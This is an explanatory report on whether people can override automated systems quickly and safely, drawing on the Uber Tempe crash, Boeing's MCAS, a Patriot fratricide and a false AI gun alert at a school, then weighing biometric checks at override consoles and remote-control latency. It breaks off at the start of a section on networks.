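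On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a mapped route with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video. The data give most times to a tenth of a second, and the operator's last action to a hundredth.

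| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Laser sensor detects an unknown object; software assumes it is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 mph | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Software classes her as a bicycle |
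| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Software classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Software classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| About 1 | – | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Operator turns the steering wheel, which disengages the software |

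The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had detected the pedestrian early enough, but it discarded her previous positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept losing track of where she was heading. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator could take control. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the hazard remained and the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked. If the permitted braking could not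 prevent one, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

The delay resembled a one-second veto window, but the operator had to brake or steer the vehicle herself rather than cancel an action. She also got no signal when the second began.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had braked at once, within Uber's limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The improvement is small because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach its permitted maximum. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes.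 A slower car would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

### What Uber assumed of the operator

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and their foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Because the car gave no alert when the suppression began, operators had to recognise the emergency themselves. They also had to tell real danger from a software error, since Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

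An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. Because drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane, NTSB investigators allowed that even a careful driver might not have seen the pedestrian until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Overall, the investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. Most of the drivers in the simulator trials who saw a pedestrian emerge braked in about one second, though they were driving the car themselves.

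The operator had driven the route 73 times under automation. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She turned the wheel about one second after she finally looked up, which would have come close to meeting a one-second limit but was far too late to help the pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross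 there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its standard system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Without driver input, it avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

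When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second suppression, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and restored the second operator. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Two interventions that worked

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the same operator that the automated system was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. NTSB describes no hazard at that moment, so she may only have had to take hold of the wheel. Still, she took over within seconds when she had a clear signal and one obvious response, whereas in the emergency she got no signal until 0.2 seconds before impact.

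Another Uber operator took control when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane and approached rapidly. The operator steered away, and the test car avoided the oncoming vehicle but hit a parked car. The NTSB gives no reaction time, so we can't say whether the operator acted within a second. The operator could see the danger through the windscreen and did not first have to work out whether the software was wrong.

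### What Boeing assumed of pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

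Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system, within four seconds, according to the US House transportation committee's final report of 2020. The FAA's autopilot guidance allows the same total time in cruise. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

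In safety recommendations issued in 2019, the NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested its assumption. The pilots in Boeing's simulator experienced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so they didn't face the other warnings that such a failure sets off. On the Ethiopian flight, those warnings began just after take-off. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives roughly this sequence, counted from the first activation of MCAS:

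- **0 seconds:** MCAS moves the stabiliser to lower the nose, for about nine seconds.
- **20 seconds:** MCAS activates again.
- **35 seconds:** The first officer calls for the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, and the captain agrees.
- **3 minutes 10 seconds:** With the motor off, the crew have been unable to raise the nose enough by hand, and they use the electric control again.
- **3 minutes 20 seconds:** MCAS lowers the nose once more, and the aircraft crashes within about half a minute.

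Amid several alarms, the crew took about 35 seconds to identify the right switches, almost nine times as long as Boeing had assumed. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in the bad position MCAS had moved it to. The aircraft was by then flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air on the tail.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric switch on his control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after each time he released the switch. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The captain eventually handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off.

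A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. After several minutes, much longer than Boeing had assumed a crew would take, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to their destination. They succeeded because they had enough height and a third pilot in the cockpit to help think about the problem. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about how crews would respond were consistent with industry guidance but turned out to be wrong.

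### One minute to identify a Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board of inquiry summary that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004. That is much longer than the few seconds that ARI describes for Patriot supervisors.

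The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began to track the Tornado. The symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched a missile in self-defence. The board thought the Tornado's equipment for answering such queries had probably lost power. It also found that the missile battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft.

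The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many such weapons from around the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could contact their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. They controlled the launch, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check.

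The board found that the Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A longer minimum decision time might therefore have saved the aircraft, which a faster decision could not have done. But the crew had reason to believe that a missile was about to hit them, and a compulsory delay would have been very dangerous if they had been right.

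### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system from the company Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding a bag of crisps. Staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway. The Baltimore Banner published the school officials' timeline, and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* adds the time of dispatch from a lawsuit that four students filed on 17 November 2026:

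| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | School safety staff review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 | Officers arrive |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the police search. The school officials' timeline, the lawsuit and Omnilert's account all place it within minutes of the alert, so the earlier time is much more likely.

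People checked the image twice. Omnilert's staff looked at it first and, the company told CBS News, "verified and forwarded" it "within seconds". The school system's staff then took up to two minutes and recognised the mistake. The two groups had different tasks, so the extra time may not be why the second check was better. Omnilert says it forwards anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, while the school's staff had to decide whether to call the police.

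East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* describes the intended procedure, in which trained school safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. But the alert also went directly to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, and the principal could start a police response by contacting the school's officer herself.

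Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators she noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. School officials said they had trained principals in person, but investigators could not confirm this because they received no attendance records.

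The students allege instead in their lawsuit that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, and their lawyer asks whether she had the authority to do that. If the officials are right, she didn't know about the cancellation. The inspector general's account supports them, but on this point it relies on the principal's own statement. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, and that none of the ten police recipients told them about the cancellation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

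According to the complaint, officers handcuffed and searched all four students. Seventeen minutes had passed since the alert was cancelled. A button that cancelled the alert in under a second would have saved two minutes at most, and the principal would still have had the original alert on her phone. As with Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, some people knew the alert was false well before others stopped acting on it.

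The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the alert in the same format, and holding training twice a year. Training is especially important because staff see many false alerts. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather still believes race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

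### Time, information, authority and communication

The four cases differ in what went wrong, and a shortage of time explains less than one might expect.

| Case | Time | Information | Authority | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Two to four seconds for an attentive operator; about one for this one | No alert until 0.2 s before impact | Operator could take over at once | Software did not signal that it was withholding braking |
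| 737 MAX | Minutes in total, but four seconds in Boeing's assumption | Several misleading alarms from one faulty sensor | Crew could cut the power, but not easily undo the damage | Manual did not describe MCAS |
| Patriot | About one minute | False missile symbol, no reply from the aircraft | Crew controlled the launch | Poor links to headquarters |
| Baltimore County | About 17 minutes from cancellation to arrival | School safety staff recognised the mistake | Principal could start a police response separately | She and the responding officers did not act on the cancellation |

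In all four cases, someone lacked correct information, if we count the principal not knowing about the cancellation. Time was extremely short only in Tempe, mainly because the operator was looking away. The Uber car already gave up control as soon as she turned the wheel, so requiring it to do so within a second would have changed nothing there. An identity check would not have stopped any of the mistakes either, because the operator, the pilots, the Patriot crew and the principal were all who they claimed to be.

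Sorting the failures into four columns makes them look more separate than they were. Better communication would have given the Patriot crew better information, and a second operator in Tempe could have made up for the first one's inattention. Investigators also know how each event ended, so they can see the missed opportunity more easily than the people involved could.

These cases are well known because the intervention failed, so they can't show how often people fail to intervene. Successful interventions leave much less evidence. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in roughly the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in every one something hit or damaged a car. If an operator braked in time, the event would not be on that list. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Checking whether fewer than 0.1%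 of interventions came too late would require a record of every intervention on those trips.

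## Why authenticate the operator, and can a biometric check be fast and reliable enough?

A system that obeys anyone's command gives an intruder as much power as its operator. At about 11:40 p.m. on 7 April 2017, someone set off all 156 outdoor sirens that Dallas, Texas, normally uses to warn of tornadoes. The sirens sounded on and off for more than an hour and a half. Each time staff thought they had silenced them, the intruder started them again, until the city shut down the whole system. Residents had called 911 more than 4,400 times by 3 a.m., and some waited up to six minutes for an answer. An intruder could also block a response, for example by recalling police officers or ending a lockdown.

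City officials said the Dallas intruder had used radio rather than the city's computer network. Security researchers suspected a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine command, perhaps during a monthly siren test, and transmits it again. A fingerprint reader at the operator's desk would not have prevented this, because the intruder wasn't using the desk. The sirens needed to check that each command was new and came from the city's equipment. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this kind of protection. If each message contains a value that is valid only once, the receiver can recognise and ignore an old message. A computer can usually do this in milliseconds, without involving the operator. A rule that required only a biometric check of the operator would leave a system open to the same attack.

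### The right person and the wrong alert

Authentication doesn't stop an authorised person from making a mistake. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. By his own account, he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. According to a 2018 report by the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, the software prompted him to confirm the alert, and he did. Nobody else had to approve it. He was on duty and had the authority to send alerts, so a biometric check would have accepted him.

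The correction took 38 minutes:

- **8:09:** The governor, David Ige, learns that the alert is false.
- **8:12:** The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission but sends no all-clear to people who have already received it.
- **8:20:** The agency posts a correction on social media.
- **8:24:** The governor posts one too.
- **8:45:** A correction reaches people's phones.

Ige later said he hadn't known his Twitter password. If he could have logged in with a fingerprint, he might have told the public many minutes earlier that the alarm was false. But the password delayed only his own post. The official correction was late because the agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, and staff consulted federal officials before sending one.

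The agency later required two people to approve an alert, and it prepared a cancellation message. A second person can catch an honest mistake that an identity check would miss. However, requiring two people to approve a cancellation too could slow the next correction.

### A name beside each command

Authentication also links each override to a person. If three guards share one login, the log records only that someone at the desk cancelled the alarm. IEEE recommends biometrics partly because they produce an "irrefutable log" of who used what and when. "Irrefutable" is too strong, because a colleague can press a button on a console that someone else has unlocked, and biometric checks sometimes accept the wrong person.

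Shared equipment makes it harder to tell who did what. *Using Mobile Device Biometrics for Authenticating First Responders* (Fisher, Faatz and colleagues, 2021) describes ambulance crews who pass a single device between them and shift workers who collect one at the start of work. One user's login can remain active when the next person takes over, even though the employer may need a record of each person's actions. People are more likely to share a login if logging in is slow, so a quick check could make that record more accurate.

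Even a correct log of names does not record what each person saw. To determine whether the principal in Baltimore County knew that staff had cancelled the alert, investigators would need both her name and a record of what her phone displayed.

### How the check works

Biometrics appeal to emergency services because users don't have to remember or fetch anything. Fisher and colleagues warn that even a few seconds' delay could make an emergency worse.

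The system first enrols each operator by storing a template, which is a compact mathematical description of the finger or face. A later check has four steps:

1. **Capture:** A sensor or camera records the finger or face.
2. **Liveness test:** Software looks for signs of a fake, such as a photograph or an artificial finger.
3. **Comparison:** Software turns the recording into a new template and calculates how similar it is to the stored one.
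4. **Threshold:** The system accepts the person if the similarity score is high enough.

Two recordings of the same finger always differ slightly, so a fingerprint check can't require an exact match as a password check does. Designers instead set a threshold for how similar the recordings must be. Raising it increases the false rejection rate, the share of attempts by the rightful user that the check refuses. Lowering it increases the false acceptance rate, the share of attempts by other people that the check accepts.

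To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the operator's scores average 80 and strangers' scores average 30, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold | Operator refused | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 9.7% | 0.01% |
| 64 | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 57 | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 49 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

According to NIST, designers usually set the threshold high enough to keep strangers out, because a rightful user who fails can try again or use another method. An operator with one second may not have time for either. A button inside a guarded room could reasonably use a lower threshold, since a stranger would first have to get into the room, but a command that can be sent from anywhere on the internet needs a higher one.

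A console shared by a team is easier to fool. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, certifies biometric products. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) gives a formula for a user who enrols several fingers:

combined false acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*B*,

where *f* is the rate for one finger and *B* the number of fingers. Similar arithmetic applies when a console doesn't know who is pressing the button and compares the finger with those of all 20 authorised operators. If *f* is 0.01%, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of them is about 0.2%, or one in 500. The operators could avoid this by identifying themselves first, for example with a card, but this takes time too.

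### How long the check takes

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests biometric systems with volunteers, mainly to find equipment for airports and borders. In 2018 the average system captured a usable face image from 65% of people within five seconds, and the best from 99.44%, according to the winning company's announcement in Biometric Update's *Gemalto shines at DHS 2018 Biometric Technology Rally*. Defense Daily reported that in 2019 seven of the 14 capture systems averaged less than five seconds per person, and six of those seven used face cameras.

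By 2022 DHS was testing facial recognition on groups of two and four people. Systems had to identify at least 95% of people in less than three seconds each, according to Federal News Network's *DHS S&T concludes facial recognition can work for small groups*. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reported that the best combination of camera and software identified 97% in less than two seconds each.

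These results are too slow for a one-second rule, but they are not a fair test of an override console because people at an airport have to walk up to the camera. The 2.7-second average in Biometric Update's *Tascent facial recognition excels at DHS 2019 Biometric Technology Rally*, another company announcement, includes walking through an eight-foot zone. An operator already sitting in front of a camera, or with a finger already on a sensor, could be much quicker.

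Liveness tests can take longer than all the other steps combined. Active systems require the user to respond to prompts, while passive systems only analyse the image. DHS recently tested six active and 12 passive systems that check selfies. The table gives results for three of them, from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

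| System | Type | Average time | Real people refused | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy | Active | Just under 18.1 s | About 6% | 0% |
| Idemia | Active | 23 s | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Paravision | Passive | 2.3 s | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |

Even Identy's system, the fastest of the active ones, would be too slow for an emergency that leaves only a few seconds. Paravision's was the only one of the 12 passive systems to meet DHS's limit for accepting fakes. Paravision reported that its system averaged under one second in an earlier DHS test, but the newer result is more than twice as long. The tests may have used different software and equipment, so the newer figure doesn't disprove the older one, but a standard should rely on a test of the console it covers.

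Certification doesn't guarantee speed. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a single transaction can include several attempts and should not exceed 30 seconds. A certified product could therefore take up to 30 times as long as the proposed rule allows for the entire override.

### Refusing the right person

The FIDO Alliance accepts a false rejection rate of up to 7% at its lower levels and 5% at its higher ones. NIST recommends a rate below 5%. Fisher and colleagues report that Google allowed 10% for unlocking Android phones. Good products do better than these limits. The FIDO Alliance applies its limit to the upper end of a confidence interval and expects manufacturers to aim well below it to be sure of passing.

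The best-known figures from phone makers give the chance that a phone will accept a random stranger. Apple puts it at about one in a million for face recognition, and one in 50,000 for a fingerprint if the owner has enrolled one finger. A control room can't use these figures to work out how often the phone will refuse its owner. Fisher and colleagues add that independent evaluators can't examine the components of these systems because the software is proprietary, although laboratories can test the phone as a whole.

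False rejection rates also vary with place and equipment. At European airports in 2013, face-recognition gates wrongly refused 1.36% of travellers in Portugal and 18.18% in Denmark, according to *Multi-Spectral Facial Biometrics in Access Control* (2020). In DHS's 2022 test, most errors came from the camera rather than the software that compares faces. Better comparison software would therefore do little to help recognise an operator whose face is in shadow or behind smoke.

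Protective equipment is a predictable cause of failure. Latex gloves normally prevent a fingerprint check, and firefighters' face masks interfere with face recognition. Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reported that systems in DHS's 2021 test correctly identified an average of 95% of people without masks but only 86% of people with them. A respirator covers more of the face than a pandemic mask, so it could have a larger effect.

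Fingerprint readers may also fail on sweaty or dirty fingers. IEEE mentions sensors that use several wavelengths of light to read wet and dirty fingers, but gives no measurements of how well they work. There is little evidence on how stress affects biometric checks, because volunteers at a test gate aren't dealing with an emergency. A frightened operator might press too briefly or turn away from the camera to look at the alarm.

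Biometric checks may fail more often for some operators than for others. In 2022, only nine of 40 combinations of camera and software identified at least 95% of people of every skin tone, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023). An average failure rate for the whole workforce could hide a much higher rate for one operator, who might be alone on the night shift.

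### Fifty refusals in a thousand

Suppose a check wrongly refuses 5% of attempts and operators try to make 1,000 genuine overrides over several years. The first attempt would fail in about 50 cases. If each failure is pure chance, a second attempt would also fail in two or three of those cases, and a third would let in almost everyone.

But the cause of a failure often persists. If 30 of the 50 operators are wearing gloves, a second attempt will leave about 31 locked out, and further attempts won't bring that below 30. Those 30 have to take off their gloves or use another method, and either could take longer than the emergency allows.

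If there is time for only one attempt, the identity check causes 50 late interventions even if every operator makes the right decision instantly. If failures were purely random, the operator would need time for three attempts to meet Sherry and Bashatah's 0.1% limit. With the gloves, no number of attempts is enough. A product that only just met the FIDO Alliance's 5% limit would do worse than this example suggests, because its rate already includes any retries within a transaction.

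Whether the check is worth those refusals depends on how many intruders it stops. If one intruder reaches the console for every 1,000 genuine overrides, the check blocks one harmful command and 50 legitimate ones. In that case, it does more good than harm only if the intruder's command would cause more than 50 times as much damage as refusing an average legitimate override. A visible check may also deter intruders, though this benefit is hard to measure. Still, the comparison suggests that a locked door to the control room could be better protection than a fingerprint reader on the button.

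### A pistol that recognises its owner

People who keep a gun for self-defence face the same trade-off. A pistol that fires only for its owner could save the life of a child who finds it, but the owner may need to fire it within a second or two. The American company Biofire sells a pistol with a fingerprint reader in the grip and a face-recognition camera at the back, either of which can unlock it.

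Biofire advertises that its pistol unlocks as soon as the owner picks it up. In a 2023 demonstration that Reuters watched, a prototype twice failed to fire, which the company's founder blamed on pre-production parts rather than the recognition technology. Neither the advertisement nor that one demonstration is strong evidence of how well the pistols now on sale work. Anyone copying the design for a control room would need independent tests with wet, dirty and shaking hands.

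The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published specifications in 2016 for police pistols with built-in locks. An officer must be able to draw and fire the pistol as quickly as the same pistol without a lock, and it must still fire if the lock malfunctions. The agency therefore decided that a pistol that won't fire for an officer is a greater danger than one that fires for an unauthorized person. Parents might decide the opposite for a gun at home.

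Designers must also decide whether an override button should still work when its fingerprint reader breaks. The answer should depend on what the button does. Disabling the button means a technical fault can take control away from the operator during an emergency, but letting anyone use it gives an intruder a reason to break the reader.

### Emergency action before access control

Security engineers in factories and power stations already have a rule that resolves this conflict in the operator's favour. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) states that a password on an operator's control screen, for example, must not interfere with emergency actions, and it recommends strict physical security around such systems. The 2015 edition describes a stressed operator who enters the wrong password several times and is locked out during the emergency. It also warns that gloves,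 safety glasses and industrial chemicals can make biometric devices fail.

IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard on the security of industrial control systems, requires that access control not prevent essential functions, which include the operator's ability to see and control the process. The system must not lock out accounts used for these functions, even temporarily, and recording who did what must not add significant delay. The standard provides for two-person approval of dangerous actions but advises against it when safety depends on an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

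NIST's identity guidelines, written mainly for online government services, are much stricter about biometrics. They allow a biometric check only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a card or security key. One reason is that faces and fingerprints aren't secret. Someone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and ordinary false acceptance tests don't measure resistance to such deliberate attacks. The guidelines also require a non-biometric alternative for every user and prohibit voice comparison. If a standard copied these conditions, operators would need a physical authenticator as well as a fingerprint, and biometrics would lose the advantage of leaving them nothing to fetch.

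The two sets of rules conflict most directly over repeated failures. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system has a sufficiently good liveness test, NIST's identity guidelines require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. This is sensible for a website, where an attacker may try thousands of times, but in a control room an operator with wet fingers could trigger the delay by trying again. IEC 62443-3-3 prohibits this kind of temporary lockout. A standard that combined biometric authentication with a sub-second override would have to follow the IEC rule, at least for stopping dangerous machinery.

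### Moving the check out of the emergency

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to check the operator's identity at another time. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Delay at the override | Who can give the command | Whose name is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at every override | Full check, plus any retries | People whom the check accepts | The person who passed the check |
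| Check at the start of the shift | None | Anyone at the unlocked console | The person who logged in |
| Continuous check | None, unless a recent check has failed | The person whom the camera or sensor recognises | The recognised person |
| Break-glass access | Time to open a cover or confirm an emergency | Anyone who accepts a later review | Whoever reviewers can identify |
| Free stopping, authenticated restarting | None to stop; full check to restart | Anyone can stop; authorised people can restart | The person who restarts |

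Authenticating the operator at the start of the shift lets them act immediately when an alarm comes, and leaves time for a retry or a second method if the first attempt fails. The main risk is that the operator leaves the console unlocked and unattended. Office computers lock after a few minutes without activity, but an operator may have nothing to do for hours, so a console that did the same would often be locked when an alarm came. Locking the console when the operator leaves, for example when a badge moves out of range, would be better. Biofire's pistol similarly stays unlocked only while sensors detect a hand on the grip. At a shift change, the console should keep the old login until it has accepted the new one, so that someone can always use it.

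Operators who receive alerts on their phones need a separate login to the response system. Fisher and colleagues point out that unlocking a phone with a fingerprint doesn't authenticate the user to a remote system, because that system usually can't detect how, or whether, the user unlocked the phone.

A continuous check could confirm every few seconds that the same person is still at the console. NIST doesn't accept a face on camera as proof that someone intends to approve a command, since the person may be facing the camera for another reason. With an override, the operator shows that intent by pressing the button, after the camera has already confirmed who they are.

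However, frequent checks produce frequent errors. A camera that checks a guard every ten seconds makes 2,880 checks in an eight-hour shift. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it would wrongly refuse him 144 times. Even if the console locked only after three refusals in a row, and failures were independent, it would still lock about once every three shifts. In reality, a guard who turns to another screen might fail many checks in a row. A failed check should therefore alert a supervisor and leave the stop button working.

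Continuous checks also record workers all day, which creates legal problems. EU data protection law prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law. Consent is a weak basis at work, since employees may fear the consequences of refusing. In Illinois, an employer must tell workers in writing why it is collecting their fingerprints and obtain a written release. In a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that every scan without consent was a separate violation. Under that rule, a camera that checked every ten seconds could have produced thousands of violations per shift. In 2024, the legislature limited each worker to a single award.

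Employers can reduce the privacy risk by keeping each template on the operator's own card or device. A central database spares operators from enrolling on every device, but a single break-in could expose everyone's templates, and operators can't change their fingerprints as they would a stolen password.

Break-glass access lets someone bypass normal access control in an emergency. The system logs each use, and someone reviews it afterwards. Hospitals use it to let doctors open the records of patients who aren't normally theirs. A control room could have an override button under a cover that sounds an alarm and photographs the user when it opens. IEC 62443-3-3 includes a related function that lets a supervisor override the normal limits on a user's authority for a set time. Break-glass access works only if staff seldom need it. If the fingerprint reader fails so often that people open the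 cover every week, reviewers will probably stop examining each case, and an intruder's use may go unnoticed.

### When anyone may stop the system

On machinery, it is already normal to require authentication for restarting but not for stopping. Anyone can press the red emergency button on a machine tool, but on some models a worker needs a key to release it afterwards. An unnecessary stop loses production, but having to find a card first could delay a necessary stop long enough for a colleague to lose a hand.

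This works because a stopped machine tool is usually in a safe state. Many automated responses protect people only while they run, so an attacker may want to stop them. A gunman inside a school, for example, would press a button that ended the lockdown. A prankster who silenced Dallas's sirens during a real tornado might do more harm than the intruder who set them off.

Designers can often split a command into a part anyone can use and a part that requires authentication. In a lockdown, for example, anyone could always open the doors from the inside, but only authorised staff could unlock the entrances from the outside. Some fire-suppression systems that flood a room with gas have an abort switch that works only while someone holds it down. Anyone still in the room can delay the gas without identifying themselves, but the countdown resumes when they let go. A brief delay that anyone can trigger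 would also suit some false alarms, because it gives staff time to check without letting a stranger cancel the response permanently. On some trains, passengers can pull the emergency brake, but the driver can postpone the stop until the train has left a tunnel.

Whether anyone should be free to stop the machine also depends on where the button is. Someone who presses a button on the factory floor has to be there, where others can see them. A stop command sent by radio or over the internet can come from someone far away and out of sight, so the receiving machine should at least check that the command is new and comes from an authorised console.

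## Can the machinery respond within a second?

Most machines can start carrying out a command within a second, even when the operator is in another building. Finishing can take much longer, because a train or a large valve needs many seconds to complete the action after its controller accepts the command.

### Half a second to turn a wheel

A remotely steered car has most of the technical links of an override. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured delays in a prototype that an operator in Luxembourg steered from a nearby building over a commercial mobile network. Gyroscopes recorded when the operator's wheel and the car's wheel began to turn. A light sensor on the operator's screen recorded when the screen showed a lamp in front of the car's camera. The car was parked, so the tests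 didn't cover braking.

On 5G the whole loop took 499 milliseconds on average:

| Link | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | About 120 ms |
| Preparing the video | 39 ms |
| Sending the video | 15 ms |
| Decoding the video | 10.5 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Sending the command | 10 ms |
| Car's steering mechanism | About 270 ms |

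The camera and the steering clearly account for most of the delay, even though their figures are estimates, which Provost and colleagues got by subtracting everything else from the total. The network accounts for only about 25 milliseconds, and 4G was barely slower than 5G. A better camera and steering motor would therefore speed up an override more than a better mobile connection would.

Other systems have similar video delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026), most laboratory measurements fell between 150 and 160 milliseconds, and a network would add up to 20 more. Cauchi and colleagues consider this workable for remote driving, although they give 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target.

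Much lower figures may not cover the whole delay. *ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average video delay of 43 milliseconds for a drone on a private 5G network and 78 milliseconds on a public one. But the timing may have started after the drone's video software received the image, which would leave out some of the camera's delay.

### Wires, mobile networks and satellites

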